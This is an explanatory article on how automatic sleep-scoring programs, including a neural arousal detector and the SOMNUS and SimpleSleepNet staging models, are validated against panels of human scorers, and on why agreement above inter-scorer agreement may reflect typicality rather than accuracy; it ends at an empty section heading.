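# Validating AI systems that outperform their human labellers: lessons from agreement between sleep scorers

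## How sleep is scored and how agreement between scorers is measured

Polysomnography is the overnight recording of a sleeping person's brain waves, eye movements, muscle tone, breathing, heart rhythm and blood oxygen. Doctors use the recording, called a polysomnogram, to diagnose sleep apnoea, narcolepsy and other disorders. A trained scorer, called an annotator in other fields, must first go through the whole recording and label what the signals show.

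At a hospital in Singapore, technologists took a little over 70 minutes on average to score a night of sleep, while a commercial program took 43 seconds (Choo, Mok and colleagues, 2023, *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system*). Developers train such programs on nights that scorers have already labelled, then test them on other nights that scorers have labelled. But two scorers who receive the same night will label a good part of it differently. A program can therefore agree with a group of scorers more closely than the scorers agree among themselves, and some now do. What that proves about the program depends on where the labels come from and how researchers measure agreement, and it matters in any field where people supply both the training labels and the test.

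### Stages, epochs and arousals

Scorers divide the night into 30-second epochs and assign each epoch one of five stages. Stage W is wakefulness, stages N1, N2 and N3 run from light to deep sleep, and stage R is rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. Scorers rely mainly on the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, and on recordings of eye movement and chin muscle tone. N1 shows a low-voltage EEG of mixed frequencies, sometimes with slow eye movements. N2 adds short bursts called sleep spindles and large single waves called K complexes. N3 has high, slow waves. In stage R, the eyes move rapidly and the chin muscle relaxes, while the EEG looks much like that of light sleep. The sequence of labels forms a hypnogram, a chart of the night from which clinics calculate total sleep time, time awake after falling asleep and similar figures.

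The scoring rules come from a manual that the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) publishes and revises; Version 3 appeared in February 2023. Besides the stages, the manual covers arousals, which are brief wake-like shifts in brain activity during sleep. Pitkänen, Nikkonen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre arousal scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution*, quote the current rule, which requires an abrupt shift in EEG frequency that includes theta waves (about 4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha waves (8 to 13) or frequencies above 16 that are not spindles. The shift must last at least three seconds and follow at least ten seconds of stable sleep. In stage R, chin muscle activity must also rise for at least one second.

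The arousal index is the number of arousals per hour of sleep, a standard measure of how fragmented sleep was. Arousals also affect other labels. Some partial reductions in breathing count as events only if an arousal accompanies them, and an arousal during N2 or R can require the scorer to switch to N1.

### Why no instrument reads off the true stage

Sleep stages depend on written rules in a way that temperature does not. The brain's activity changes gradually through the night, and committees have divided it into five stages. The book chapter *Sleep Stage Scoring* reports that laboratories used rules by Rechtschaffen and Kales from 1968 until 2007, when the AASM's manual merged the old stages 3 and 4 into N3. A stretch of EEG correctly labelled stage 4 in 2006 could therefore be correctly labelled N3 in 2008.

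Scorers can check some of the rules by measuring, such as whether a shift lasted three seconds, or whether slow waves taller than 75 microvolts fill the fifth of an epoch that N3 requires. Other rules need judgement, such as whether a shift was abrupt, whether the sleep before it was stable, or which stage fills more of an epoch that starts as N2 and ends as N3. Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues (2023), in *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project*, suspect that even where scorers could measure, some add up the exact length of the slow waves while others go by the general look of the epoch. About one person in ten also shows no alpha rhythm on closing their eyes, so the scorer lacks a useful sign that the sleeper has passed from wakefulness to N1. Choo and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, attribute most disagreement about stages to epochs that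 have no clear classification.

The label is a human judgement made under written rules. Researchers call it the reference label when they test a scorer or a program against it, whether or not it is correct. True accuracy is how often a scorer or program matches the correct answer, which nobody observes for most sleep recordings. "Correct" can mean either the label that a flawless application of the manual would produce or the label that best tracks something people care about, such as whether the night left the sleeper tired. A program could be more accurate than its scorers in one sense and less accurate in the other.

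### Four measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the number of epochs (or seconds) that two labellers gave the same label, divided by the total. It is very misleading when one label is much more common than the other, and arousals are rare. The ten scorers studied by Pitkänen and colleagues marked between 1.1% and 4.2% of recording time as arousals.

Suppose scorers A and B each mark 4% of a night's seconds as arousal, and half of the seconds marked by A are also marked by B.

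| | B: arousal | B: no arousal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: arousal | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| A: no arousal | 2% | 94% | 96% |
| Total | 4% | 96% | 100% |

The two scorers' raw agreement is 96% (2% of seconds that both marked plus 94% that neither marked), even though each missed half of what the other found. A third scorer who marked nothing would also agree with each of them on 96% of seconds.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Its formula, which *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out with a derivation, is

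kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement to expect by chance, if each scorer kept their own overall rate of arousals but scattered them at random. In the example Pe is 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9232. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or about 0.48. The dozing scorer gets exactly 0. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two scorers, and real data show the same gap: for breathing events, *Temporal and sleep stage‐dependent agreement in manual scoring of respiratory events* reports a second-by-second raw agreement of 94% and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32.

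Kappa also depends on how much of the recording the scorers mark. If A and B each marked 40% of seconds and still overlapped on half of them, kappa would drop to 0.17, because chance alone would produce an overlap of 40%. A kappa for arousals therefore can't be compared directly with a kappa for sleep stages, and Nikkonen and colleagues warn against comparing values directly even between two datasets of the same kind.

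The F1-score leaves out the seconds on which both labellers found nothing. It combines precision, the share of a labeller's detections that match the reference, with recall, the share of reference events that the labeller detected:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Researchers can compute F1 second by second, or event by event with any overlap counting as a match. The choice matters because scorers can disagree about how long an arousal lasted as well as whether it happened. One scorer in the study by Pitkänen and colleagues marked 6,098 arousals, close to the average for the ten scorers, but made most of them about three seconds long, while the others' marks usually lasted between five and ten seconds. That scorer's second-by-second kappa against the majority was 0.16, while every other scorer's was at least 0.51.

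The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement on numbers, such as each sleeper's arousal index. In the version that Pitkänen and colleagues use, it is the variance between sleepers divided by the total variance, which also includes the variance between scorers and the residual variance. It approaches 1 when nearly all the variance is between sleepers. The ICC ignores timing, so two scorers who each count 18 arousals an hour in the same person are treated as agreeing on that person, even if they never mark the same second.

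### How well scorers agree

The usual benchmark for agreement on sleep stages is *Interrater reliability of sleep stage scoring*, a meta-analysis by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) that pooled 11 studies and found an overall kappa of 0.76. This is higher than its kappa for any single stage, which would be impossible within one dataset. The two sets of figures came from different studies. According to the review *Polysomnography in Transition*, seven studies supplied the overall figure and the other four supplied the figures by stage.

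The study by Nikkonen and colleagues had more scorers than most earlier ones. Ten scorers from seven centres in Europe and Australia each labelled the same 50 full-night recordings as part of the Sleep Revolution, a European research project.

| Stage | Kappa, Lee and colleagues | Kappa, Nikkonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All stages | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| W | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| N1 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| N2 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
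| N3 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| R | 0.69 | 0.86 |

All ten scorers gave the same label to 48% of epochs. They all chose N1 in 141 epochs, about 4% of those in which N1 got the most votes, and one scorer found three times as much N1 across the 50 nights as another did. Local habit explains more of this disagreement than carelessness does. The three pairs of scorers who shared a centre agreed best, with kappas of 0.78 to 0.85, while the worst pair had a kappa of 0.58. Agreement did not decline as scorers worked through a night, which suggests that carelessness does not explain much.

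Agreement between human scorers thus depends as much on who the scorers are as on the task. In *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring*, three raters reached a kappa of 0.93 for sleep stages and 0.87 for arousals, far above any value in the Sleep Revolution data. A program that exceeds the agreement within one panel might therefore fall well short of the agreement within another.

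Scorers usually agree less on arousals. On the same 50 Sleep Revolution nights, Pitkänen and colleagues found a second-by-second Fleiss' kappa of 0.40, with individual pairs ranging from 0.07 to 0.68. At least one scorer marked an arousal during 10.2% of recording time, although no single scorer marked more than 4.2%. When the researchers grouped overlapping marks into clusters, 59% came from only one or two scorers, and fewer than 28% from five or more. The ICC for the arousal index was 0.41. It was higher for arousals that scorers tied to a breathing event (0.65) than for those with no visible trigger (0.23), perhaps because scorers can use the breathing event to decide where to look. Part of the disagreement came from marks made during wakefulness, often near the start or end of the night; without them, the overall ICC rose to 0.55. The two scorers in *Feasibility and acceptance of self-applied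 home type-II PSG studies* also agreed less on arousals, with an ICC of 0.62 for the arousal index and 0.97 for the number of breathing events per hour.

### Consensus and the scorer's own vote

Researchers combine the labels from a panel of scorers into a single label, called the consensus, usually by majority vote. With ten scorers, Nikkonen and colleagues chose the stage with the most votes and broke ties, which affected 3.6% of epochs, in a fixed order that they describe as arbitrary. For arousals, Pitkänen and colleagues counted a second if at least five of the ten scorers had marked it. Counting every second marked by at least one scorer would have given more than four times as much arousal.

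Scorers agree more with a consensus than with each other. In the arousal data, the average kappa between two scorers was 0.38, while nine of the ten scorers had a kappa between 0.51 and 0.71 with the majority. This is partly because voting removes mistakes that a scorer makes alone, so the majority is a steadier reference than any individual. The higher agreement is also partly an artefact, as Pitkänen and colleagues acknowledge, because each scorer's own labels went into the majority.

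Random scoring shows how large the artefact can be. Suppose three scorers label every epoch as sleep or wake by tossing a coin. Each will match the majority of the three 75% of the time, because a scorer is in the minority only when both of the others choose the opposite label. If the same scorer is instead compared with a label decided by the other two, with a coin toss to break ties, they match 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

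The leave-one-out consensus avoids comparing scorers with their own votes by excluding the scorer under test from the panel. This matters most for small panels. *The American Academy of Sleep Medicine inter-scorer reliability program* (2013) compared more than 2,500 scorers with the majority score, so a single vote had almost no effect. A program under test normally has no vote, so a comparison in which the scorers keep theirs is biased against the program. A fair comparison leaves out one scorer and tests both that scorer and the program against the remaining members.

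Leaving a scorer out does not correct shared error, which is a mistake that voting does not remove because several scorers make it or a program has learned it from its training labels. Colleagues at one centre may misread a rule in the same way. Software can also introduce the same mistake into several people's scoring. The Sleep Revolution scorers could run an automatic analysis first and correct its output, as many clinics do. In the home recordings that *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model* describes, all ten scorers began that way. If the automatic analysis misses an arousal and most of the scorers don't add it, the consensus will record undisturbed sleep with many votes in support.

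### More accurate, or more typical

Choo and colleagues wrote that the agreement between experts provides an "upper bound" for the performance of automatic scoring. In their own study, the program agreed with two sets of expert labels at kappas of 0.73 and 0.71, slightly above the 0.70 between the two sets. The margin was not statistically significant, and some of the authors worked for the program's maker. But *Automated deep learning-based arousal detection agrees with ten expert scorers* (Pitkänen, Huttunen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an arousal detector also agreed with the Sleep Revolution scorers more than they typically agreed with each other. Simple arithmetic also shows that the agreement between experts is not an upper bound on a program's agreement with them.

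If 80% of scorers label an ambiguous kind of epoch N1 and 20% label it wake, two scorers picked at random will agree on it 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A program that always labels these epochs N1 will agree with a randomly picked scorer 80% of the time, which is more often than the scorers agree with each other. These agreement figures are the same whether the epochs are really N1 or wake. If they are N1, the program is always right and the average scorer is right 80% of the time. If they are wake, the program has learned the scorers' shared error and is always wrong, while the average scorer is right 20% of the time. Comparing the program with a leave-one-out consensus would not distinguish the two cases either.

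Only evidence that does not come from the scorers, or from labels like theirs, could show who is right. For arousals, one candidate is how sleepy people are the next day, which early studies reviewed in *The scoring of arousal in sleep* (Bonnet, Doghramji and colleagues, 2007) linked to brief arousals during the night. Most validation studies have only the panel's scores, so if a program agrees with the panel better than the panel's own members do, these studies cannot show whether it is more accurate than they are or only more typical.

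## An arousal detector that agreed with ten scorers better than they agreed with each other

In July 2026, Pitkänen and colleagues published a neural network that marks arousals second by second. They trained it on American recordings, each labelled by a single scorer, and tested it on the 50 Sleep Revolution nights that ten scorers had labelled. The network's median agreement with the ten scorers was slightly higher than the scorers' median agreement with each other, both on individual arousals and on the arousal index. The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers used the scorers' majority as the reference.

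### Who made the training labels

The training recordings came from the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), a study of heart disease in 6,814 people from six American communities. Between 2010 and 2013, more than 2,000 participants slept at home for one night wearing polysomnography sensors. According to MESA (2014), three scorers at one reading centre divided the recordings among themselves, and one scorer handled 59% of them.

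The three also scored the same nine people, so that the centre could compare them. Their average arousal indexes were 18.7, 21.0 and 27.1 per hour, so the highest scorer found about 45% more arousals than the lowest. The network had no information about who had scored which night, so it could only learn a compromise between the three, weighted towards the one who scored the most nights. Such a compromise can be better than the labels it came from because the scorers' individual mistakes partly cancel out, though any errors they share remain.

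The MESA Sleep Reading Center's *SRC Manual of Operations and Scoring Rules* (2014) required scorers to label the same epochs regularly and discuss any differences until they reached a group decision. Anyone who differed from the group by more than 10% in three exercises in a row had to retrain. The manual also set out how to mark arousals. Delta waves, which are slower than 4 cycles per second, counted towards an arousal's length if they fell within the shift in EEG frequency. A stretch in which muscle activity completely hid the EEG could also count. These conventions made the labels more consistent, and the network could learn them whether or not another centre shared them.

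Even under these rules, MESA flagged 474 of its 2,060 scored recordings because the background EEG made arousals hard to distinguish. Pitkänen and colleagues report leaving out only three recordings, all with less than an hour of sleep, so most of the doubtful labels probably stayed in the data. They used 1,642 recordings for training, 205 for choosing the best version of the network and 205 for a first test.

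### How the network marks an arousal

The network receives one EEG channel, chin muscle activity and the air pressure at the nose. Scorers see more, including eye movements, leg movements and additional EEG channels. The MESA scorers were told to check that a shift appeared on both EEG channels before marking it, which the network cannot do because it receives only one channel.

The network is an encoder followed by a decoder. The encoder condenses the signals into coarser and coarser summaries, and the decoder expands these into one output per second, so that the signal before and after each second can affect its label. The researchers first trained the network to recognise sleep stages. They then replaced its five-output final layer with a two-output layer (arousal and no arousal) and continued training the whole network on the MESA arousal labels.

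Arousals are so rare that a network could do well in training by never marking any. To prevent this, the researchers used a measure of error called focal loss. For each second it is

loss = −α (1 − p)² log(p)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the scorer's label, and α is 0.75 for seconds of arousal and 0.25 for all others. If p is 0.9, the middle factor is 0.01, and the second has almost no effect on training. If p is 0.5, the factor is 0.25. Training therefore concentrates on the seconds about which the network is unsure. Many of these are likely to be seconds where the scorer's habits decided the label.

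After training, the network labels each second with whichever of the two outputs is more probable. A further step removes any arousal shorter than three seconds. It also removes any arousal that starts less than ten seconds after the previous one ended, to follow the rule that an arousal needs ten seconds of stable sleep before it. But this step checks only that the network marked no arousal during those ten seconds, not that the person was asleep.

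### What counted as a match

The 50 test nights had different scorers from the training data and were recorded with another manufacturer's equipment. The sleepers had a median age of 42.5 and a median of 9 breathing events per hour, compared with 68 and 33 in MESA. According to Nikkonen and colleagues, the project recruited volunteers through online questionnaires. It aimed for similar numbers of healthy people and people at risk of sleep apnoea, insomnia and restless legs, but ended up with more people at risk of apnoea than planned. The test scorers followed the 2020 edition of the AASM manual, while the MESA scorers had used the 2007 edition and arousal rules from 1992.

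Pitkänen and colleagues compared arousals event by event, using the F1-score, and second by second, using kappa. Two events matched if they overlapped by at least one second. This rule favours labellers who make long marks, which are more likely to overlap with someone else's.

Developers have a lot of freedom in how they match events, so F1-scores from different papers are hard to compare. Ehrlich and colleagues reported 0.81 for another detector on MESA recordings, higher than this detector's 0.77. But Pitkänen and colleagues point out that Ehrlich's group had first extended every human mark by two seconds at the start and ten at the end.

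The majority reference for single seconds again required five of the ten scorers, so a five–five split counted as an arousal. For events, the researchers grouped overlapping marks into sequences and kept those with marks from at least five scorers. This requirement is looser, because marks by scorers A and C can belong to the same sequence without sharing a second if a mark by scorer B overlaps both.

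### The network against the scorers

The main results are medians. In the first two columns, the reference is each individual scorer in turn.

| Measure | Network with scorers | Scorers with each other | Network with majority | Scorers with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1-score, event by event | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Kappa, second by second | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| ICC of the arousal index | 0.66 | 0.59 | – | – |

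The differences between individual scorers were much larger than the network's lead. The network's F1-score was 0.33 with one scorer and 0.73 with another, and its ICC for the arousal index ranged from 0.07 to 0.87. Pairs of human scorers varied just as widely, with ICCs between 0.04 and 0.88 in Pitkänen and colleagues' 2024 study of the same nights. The 2026 paper reports no statistical test of whether 0.61 is reliably higher than 0.57, or 0.50 higher than 0.46. With ten different scorers, the network could plausibly lose its lead.

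The researchers also concede that the first two columns are not directly comparable, because the network was compared with ten scorers and each scorer with only nine. An unusual scorer therefore affects the human figure more. Ten scorers form 45 pairs, and any one scorer is in nine of them, or 20%, but in only 10% of the network's comparisons. The panel did include an unusual scorer, who made most arousals about three seconds long and agreed poorly with the majority. If that scorer's comparisons all show the lowest agreement, the human median will be at about the 38th percentile of the remaining human pairs, and the network's at about the 44th percentile of its remaining comparisons. This could account for part of the network's lead.

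The comparison with the majority is biased the other way, because the majority includes each scorer's own vote but not the network's. Whenever exactly four of the other nine scorers marked a second, the tenth scorer's vote decides the label. The F1-scores of 0.74 and 0.73 therefore probably understate how well the network did relative to the scorers. The paper does not report a comparison with a leave-one-out consensus.

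The network had an advantage over the typical scorer, but it was not the best at matching the panel's majority. Its kappa of 0.60 with that majority was near the middle of the range for nine of the ten scorers.

As the researchers expected, the network also did better on MESA, whose recordings and labels it had learned from. On the 205 MESA nights held back for testing, its F1-score was 0.77, its kappa 0.67 and its ICC for the arousal index 0.83. MESA reported similar agreement between its own scorers, with an ICC for the arousal index of 0.82 on the nine people whom all three scored and 0.83 on 19 people whom two of them scored. These samples are small, and in the MESA test the researchers divided the network's arousals by the human scorer's sleep time, which removes one source of disagreement. But the figures suggest that the network agreed with MESA's scorers about as well as they agreed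 with each other. It did better than that only in the Sleep Revolution data, where scorers from seven centres agreed much less.

### Arousals with more and fewer votes

Pitkänen and colleagues also looked at which human marks the network reproduced. The ten scorers' marks formed 15,304 sequences, and the network marked an arousal in 5,402 of them. Its share rises steeply with the number of scorers, as the published counts show:

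| Scorers who marked the arousal | Number of sequences | Share that the network also marked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5,900 | 5% |
| 2–4 | about 4,300 | 26% |
| 5–10 | about 5,100 | 79% |

The network's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own label, also rose steadily with the number of scorers who agreed. This happened even though the network was trained on only one person's labels for each night, and none of those labels came from these ten scorers. An overall F1-score would not show this pattern. A clinic could use the confidence values to send the least certain arousals to a human scorer.

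The table makes the network look a little better than it is, because one scorer contributed at least 2,500 of the arousals that nobody else marked. Ignoring that scorer's extra marks is easy and probably right. The harder cases are the about 1,079 sequences that at least five scorers marked and the network did not.

AJMC's news report *Deep Learning Model Matches Expert Agreement in Sleep Arousal Scoring* (2026) said this pattern suggests that the network's errors follow the ambiguous cases that divide scorers and are not systematic failures. The counts support the first claim but can't support the second, because a systematic error that the network shares with the scorers would appear in the table as agreement.

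### Nine-second arousals

The arousals marked by the network had a median length of 9.0 seconds, compared with 6.9 seconds for those marked by the ten scorers. Where a network mark and a human mark overlapped, the network's typically started 1.3 seconds earlier and ended 0.9 seconds later.

Pitkänen and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may detect subtle changes at the edges of an arousal that the human eye overlooks, or it may have learned the length from its training labels, which had a median length of 9.1 seconds. They add that the scorer with the three-second arousals may have lowered the test median, and that other studies have reported medians between 8.6 and 14.9 seconds.

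The second explanation fits better. It predicts a median close to 9.1 seconds, and the network's was 9.0. The published results also allow a rough check of the first. If the network could detect the edges of an arousal better than people can, its marks should also be longer than those of the MESA scorers. On the MESA test nights, the scorers marked 371,042 seconds of arousal in 32,801 events, an average of 11.3 seconds each. The network marked 418,280 seconds in 37,224 events, an average of 11.2. (The averages are higher than the medians because a few arousals last very long.) So the network's marks were longer than those of the Sleep Revolution scorers but no longer than those of the MESA scorers, who had labelled its training data.

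The longer marks may still be right. The MESA scorers may have been better at finding where an arousal starts and ends, and the network would then have learned this from them. But the length of an arousal also depends partly on scoring policy. The MESA Sleep Reading Center allowed its scorers to keep arousals as short as feasible in people with very many breathing events, because an arousal longer than 15 seconds could turn the whole epoch into wakefulness, and the breathing events in it would then drop out of the count. Agreement can't show that nine seconds is a better answer than seven when each group of scorers follows its own convention.

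The long marks also lower the network's precision when it is measured second by second, but not event by event. Against the majority, its second-by-second recall was 0.79 but its precision was only 0.50, because it marked 73,714 seconds as arousal and the majority marked only 47,012. Its event-by-event precision was 0.69.

### The 295 arousals that no scorer marked

In 295 places, about six per night, the network marked an arousal that none of the ten scorers had marked. The F1-score counts each of these as an error. But the scorers could all have missed the same arousal, because they were following the same rules, looking at the same screen layout and working through a whole night of signals. If people tend to overlook some arousals, we would expect to find them among these 295.

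The comparison depends a good deal on whether the 295 events that only the network marked are real arousals. If none are, the F1-scores against the majority remain 0.74 for the network and 0.73 for the typical scorer. If all are real and belong in the reference, the network's F1-score rises to about 0.77 and the typical scorer's falls to about 0.71, since every scorer missed all of them. The gap would then grow from about 0.01 to about 0.06. More scorers of the same kind would not help much to settle this, because they may be unable to see these arousals at all.

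A similar doubt applies to the other 1,366 sequences that the network marked, where only one to four scorers agreed with it. Under the majority rule, these all count as errors by the network, but the minority may have been right in some of them.

### Stronger EEG power in the arousals that the network marked

In addition to measuring agreement, Pitkänen and colleagues measured the EEG itself during the arousals that the network had marked and those it had not. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, to calculate how strong the EEG was in the theta band, the alpha band and the band from 16 to 40 cycles per second. They did this separately for wakefulness, non-REM sleep (N1 to N3) and REM sleep, and separately for arousals supported by at least five scorers and those supported by fewer.

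Overall, power was higher in the arousals that the network had marked, in all three bands and all three kinds of epoch. The differences were statistically significant. The medians for the highest band, in square microvolts, were:

| | Network marked, 5–10 scorers | Network marked, 0–4 scorers | Network passed over, 5–10 scorers | Network passed over, 1–4 scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wakefulness | 74.7 | 124.1 | 27.5 | 12.2 |
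| N1–N3 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 16.0 | 6.9 |
| REM sleep | 25.9 | 7.5 | 17.2 | 6.1 |

The most useful comparisons are between arousals with the same level of human support, because most of the arousals that the network passed over had been marked by only one scorer. Among arousals in N1 to N3 that at least five scorers had marked, those that the network also marked still had more alpha power and more power above 16 cycles per second, but theta power did not differ significantly. The researchers report that dividing the arousals by human support never reversed the direction of the result. However, for arousals in N1 to N3 with less support, the median theta power they give is 7.7 for those that the network marked and 21.7 for those it passed over. Either these figures or the researchers' summary must be wrong.

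This evidence rules out one way a detector could do well without recognising arousals. Many arousals follow a pause in breathing, and the network receives the air pressure at the nose, so it might have learned to mark the moments when breathing resumes and ignore the EEG. If it had, we would not expect EEG power to be higher in the arousals it marked than in the ones that only humans marked. Measuring EEG power does not depend on a scorer's judgement, so it is a more independent check than another round of human labels.

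It is only partly independent, because the three bands come from the AASM's own definition of an arousal. The MESA scorers looked for much the same frequencies, and the network learned from their labels. A network that copied the scorers perfectly, mistakes included, would also mark stretches with strong activity in these bands. The result therefore shows that the network follows the rules to some degree, but not that it follows them better than the scorers do or that the rules identify the events that disturb sleep.

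The measurement also leaves out part of the rule, which treats an arousal as a change from the preceding EEG. The researchers measured only the power during each arousal and did not subtract the power before it, so a large shift from a low-power background can look the same as a small shift from a high-power one. They recommend that future work make this comparison.

### The odd result in wakefulness

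The researchers report that in non-REM and REM sleep, arousals that more scorers marked had more power. In wakefulness, the pattern reversed for the arousals that the network marked. Those that few or no scorers had also marked had the highest power of any group in all three bands. Their median power in the highest band was 124.1, compared with 74.7 for those that at least five scorers had also marked.

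Pitkänen and colleagues suggest that the network consistently marked strong activity wherever it occurred, while scorers needed to see the context. A waking person's EEG is already fast and active, so a strong burst stands out less than it would in deep sleep. This explanation is reasonable, but it weakens the case for using power to judge who is right. Either high power is a sign of a real arousal, in which case the scorers were missing the clearest ones, or it isn't, in which case high power during sleep is weaker evidence for the network too.

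The scoring rules support the scorers here. A burst in the middle of a long stretch of wakefulness has no stable sleep before it, so it is not an arousal, however strong it is. The network's final step checks for ten seconds without an arousal, so it would let such a burst through. Muscle activity could also be mistaken for an arousal, since it can appear in the EEG at the same high frequencies. The MESA Sleep Reading Center warned its scorers not to confuse the two. The published results do not show how many of the network's marks have either cause, but the network agreed least with the majority in wakefulness, where kappa was 0.52, compared with 0.59 to 0.64 in the sleep stages. About 41% of the arousals it marked in wakefulness lacked majority support, compared with 27% in non-REM and REM sleep.

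Another possible cause the researchers mention is that the training labels lacked examples of arousals in epochs labelled as wakefulness. MESA's scorers had finished before the AASM clarified that scorers may mark arousals in some of these epochs. But the MESA centre's own manual already allowed this, which makes the explanation less convincing.

### What the researchers conclude

Pitkänen and colleagues' conclusion is more modest than the headline result. They describe the network as "on par with manual scorers" and say that researchers can reliably use it to score arousals in different recordings. AJMC quoted the same sentence with the phrase "clinical and research environments", but the conclusion in the journal mentions only research.

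The case for using the detector in research is fairly strong, even if nobody knows who is right about the disputed arousals. A study that compares thousands of sleepers needs the same standard for all of them, and human scorers find that hard to maintain. In MESA, when one scorer labelled five nights a second time, the arousal index changed by an average of 2.4 per hour. A program applies the same standard to every night. If it marks arousals slightly too long, it will do so for everyone, and many comparisons between groups will still hold.

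A diagnosis depends more on whether the arousal index is correct for an individual. Pitkänen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the network in clinical populations, and they say that testing it against clinical outcomes is essential. They also exclude children, whose sleep and scoring rules differ from those of adults. Some of the data for a first test already exist, because the MESA participants and the Icelandic volunteers both filled in the Epworth Sleepiness Scale, a questionnaire about how likely they are to doze off during the day. Where the network and a scorer give the same sleeper different arousal indexes, researchers could check which index better predicts the answers.

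## Sleep-staging programs compared with panels of five to twelve scorers

Pitkänen and colleagues did not report how their arousal detector compared with a leave-one-out consensus. For sleep stages, several research groups have labels from every member of a panel, so they can make this comparison or a similar one. The programs still outperform the human scorers. SOMNUS, for example, matched a panel of five scorers better than the best of the five did, on recordings its developers had not used for training.

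### The Dreem recordings

*Dreem Open Datasets* (Guillot, Sauvet and colleagues, 2019) introduced two sets of recordings that other developers now use to test their programs. One contains 25 nights from healthy volunteers and the other 55 nights from people with sleep apnoea. Five technologists from three sleep centres, each with more than five years' experience, scored every night independently. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Dreem, a company in Paris.

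Any panel needs a rule for ties. Guillot and colleagues settle them in favour of the "most reliable" scorer, whom they find with a measure called soft agreement. For one epoch it is

soft agreement = votes for this scorer's stage / votes for the most popular stage

where only the other four scorers vote. If they chose N2, N2, N1 and W, the fifth scorer gets 1 for choosing N2, 0.5 for N1 or W, and 0 for N3 or R. In a two–two tie, either of the leading stages earns 1. A scorer's soft agreement for the night is the average over all epochs.

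The researchers test people and programs against different references. They compare each scorer with the majority vote of the other four, breaking ties with the label of the scorer who had the highest soft agreement on that night. They train and test the programs on the consensus of the four scorers with the highest soft agreement across the whole set. Ties affected 7.3% of epochs in the healthy set and 9.9% in the apnoea set. When calculating the results, the researchers give more weight to epochs on which more scorers voted for the consensus stage.

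### From SimpleSleepNet to SOMNUS

Guillot and colleagues used these recordings to introduce SimpleSleepNet, a small neural network. Its F1-score on the healthy sleepers was 89.9%, compared with 86.8% for the average scorer and 88.7% for the best one. On the apnoea patients it reached 88.3%, compared with 84.8% and 88.0%. It matched the average scorer after training on only seven nights for healthy sleepers and 15 for apnoea patients.

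But those training nights came from the same laboratory as the test nights and had labels from the same panel. When the researchers trained SimpleSleepNet on the apnoea set and tested it on the healthy set, its F1-score was 84.8%, below the average scorer's. When they trained it on the healthy set and tested it on the apnoea set, its F1-score was 62.6%. Its lead therefore depended on training with similar sleepers and equipment, and perhaps also on learning the panel's scoring habits.

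SOMNUS avoids this problem. Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues (*SLEEPYLAND*, 2025) built it from three kinds of neural network, each trained separately on EEG, on eye movements and on both together. SOMNUS averages the probabilities they give each sleep stage. The training data came from up to 27,494 recordings in a large American archive, which includes the MESA nights but none of the Dreem nights.

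The table shows the results on the Dreem recordings. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1-scores for the five stages, so the rare stage N1 counts as much as the common stage N2.

| | Average scorer | Best scorer | SimpleSleepNet | SOMNUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, kappa | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Healthy, macro-F1 | 78.6% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 85.2% |
| Apnoea, kappa | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
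| Apnoea, macro-F1 | 72.7% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 80.2% |

SOMNUS was significantly better than every individual scorer on both measures in both sets, though not on every stage. Its lead on N3, for example, was not significant in either set.

Dei Rossi and colleagues think SOMNUS does well because its training labels came from many scorers with different styles, so it learned what those scorers have in common. Its results on the healthy nights fit this explanation, with a kappa of 0.75 to 0.82 against individual scorers and 0.89 against their consensus.

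SOMNUS also reached these results without the chin muscle signal, which the scoring rules use to define stage R. Its F1-score for R on the healthy nights was 95.8%, slightly above the best scorer's 94.4%. So a program can agree closely with scorers who follow the rules even if it doesn't follow all of them.

### Where the method rewards the typical scorer

The "most reliable" scorer in the Dreem procedure is the one who agrees most with the others. Suppose four scorers judge slow waves by eye and label some short stretches of N3 as N2, while the fifth measures the waves and correctly labels them N3. The fifth scorer will get the lowest soft agreement, so ties will be settled against that scorer. The researchers will also leave the fifth scorer out of the programs' reference, and a program that always labels such stretches N2 will appear to outperform the only person who applied the rule correctly.

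The programs also have a small advantage because they and the scorers were tested against different panels. In the healthy set, one scorer had a soft agreement of 0.84, while the other four had between 0.87 and 0.92. The researchers left the lowest-agreement scorer out of the panel used to test the programs, but included that scorer in the panels used to test the other four. This matters less in the apnoea set, where the lowest soft agreement was 0.87 and three of the other scorers had 0.88.

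Weighting the epochs also favours agreement, because it makes disputed epochs count for less. Fiorillo, Pedroncelli and colleagues (2023) called this unfair in *Multi-Scored Sleep Databases* and calculated their results without the weights. SimpleSleepNet still did better than the average scorer on both Dreem sets, so the weights do not explain its lead.

None of this makes the SOMNUS result an artefact. SOMNUS beat the best scorer by a fairly large margin and had no opportunity to learn the Dreem panel's particular habits. But it could still have learned errors that scorers everywhere share. Its networks agree with each other even more than the scorers do (average soft agreement on the healthy nights was 0.94 for the networks and 0.89 for the scorers), but this is no extra evidence that they are right, since they all learned from the same archive.

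### Somnolyzer and three larger panels

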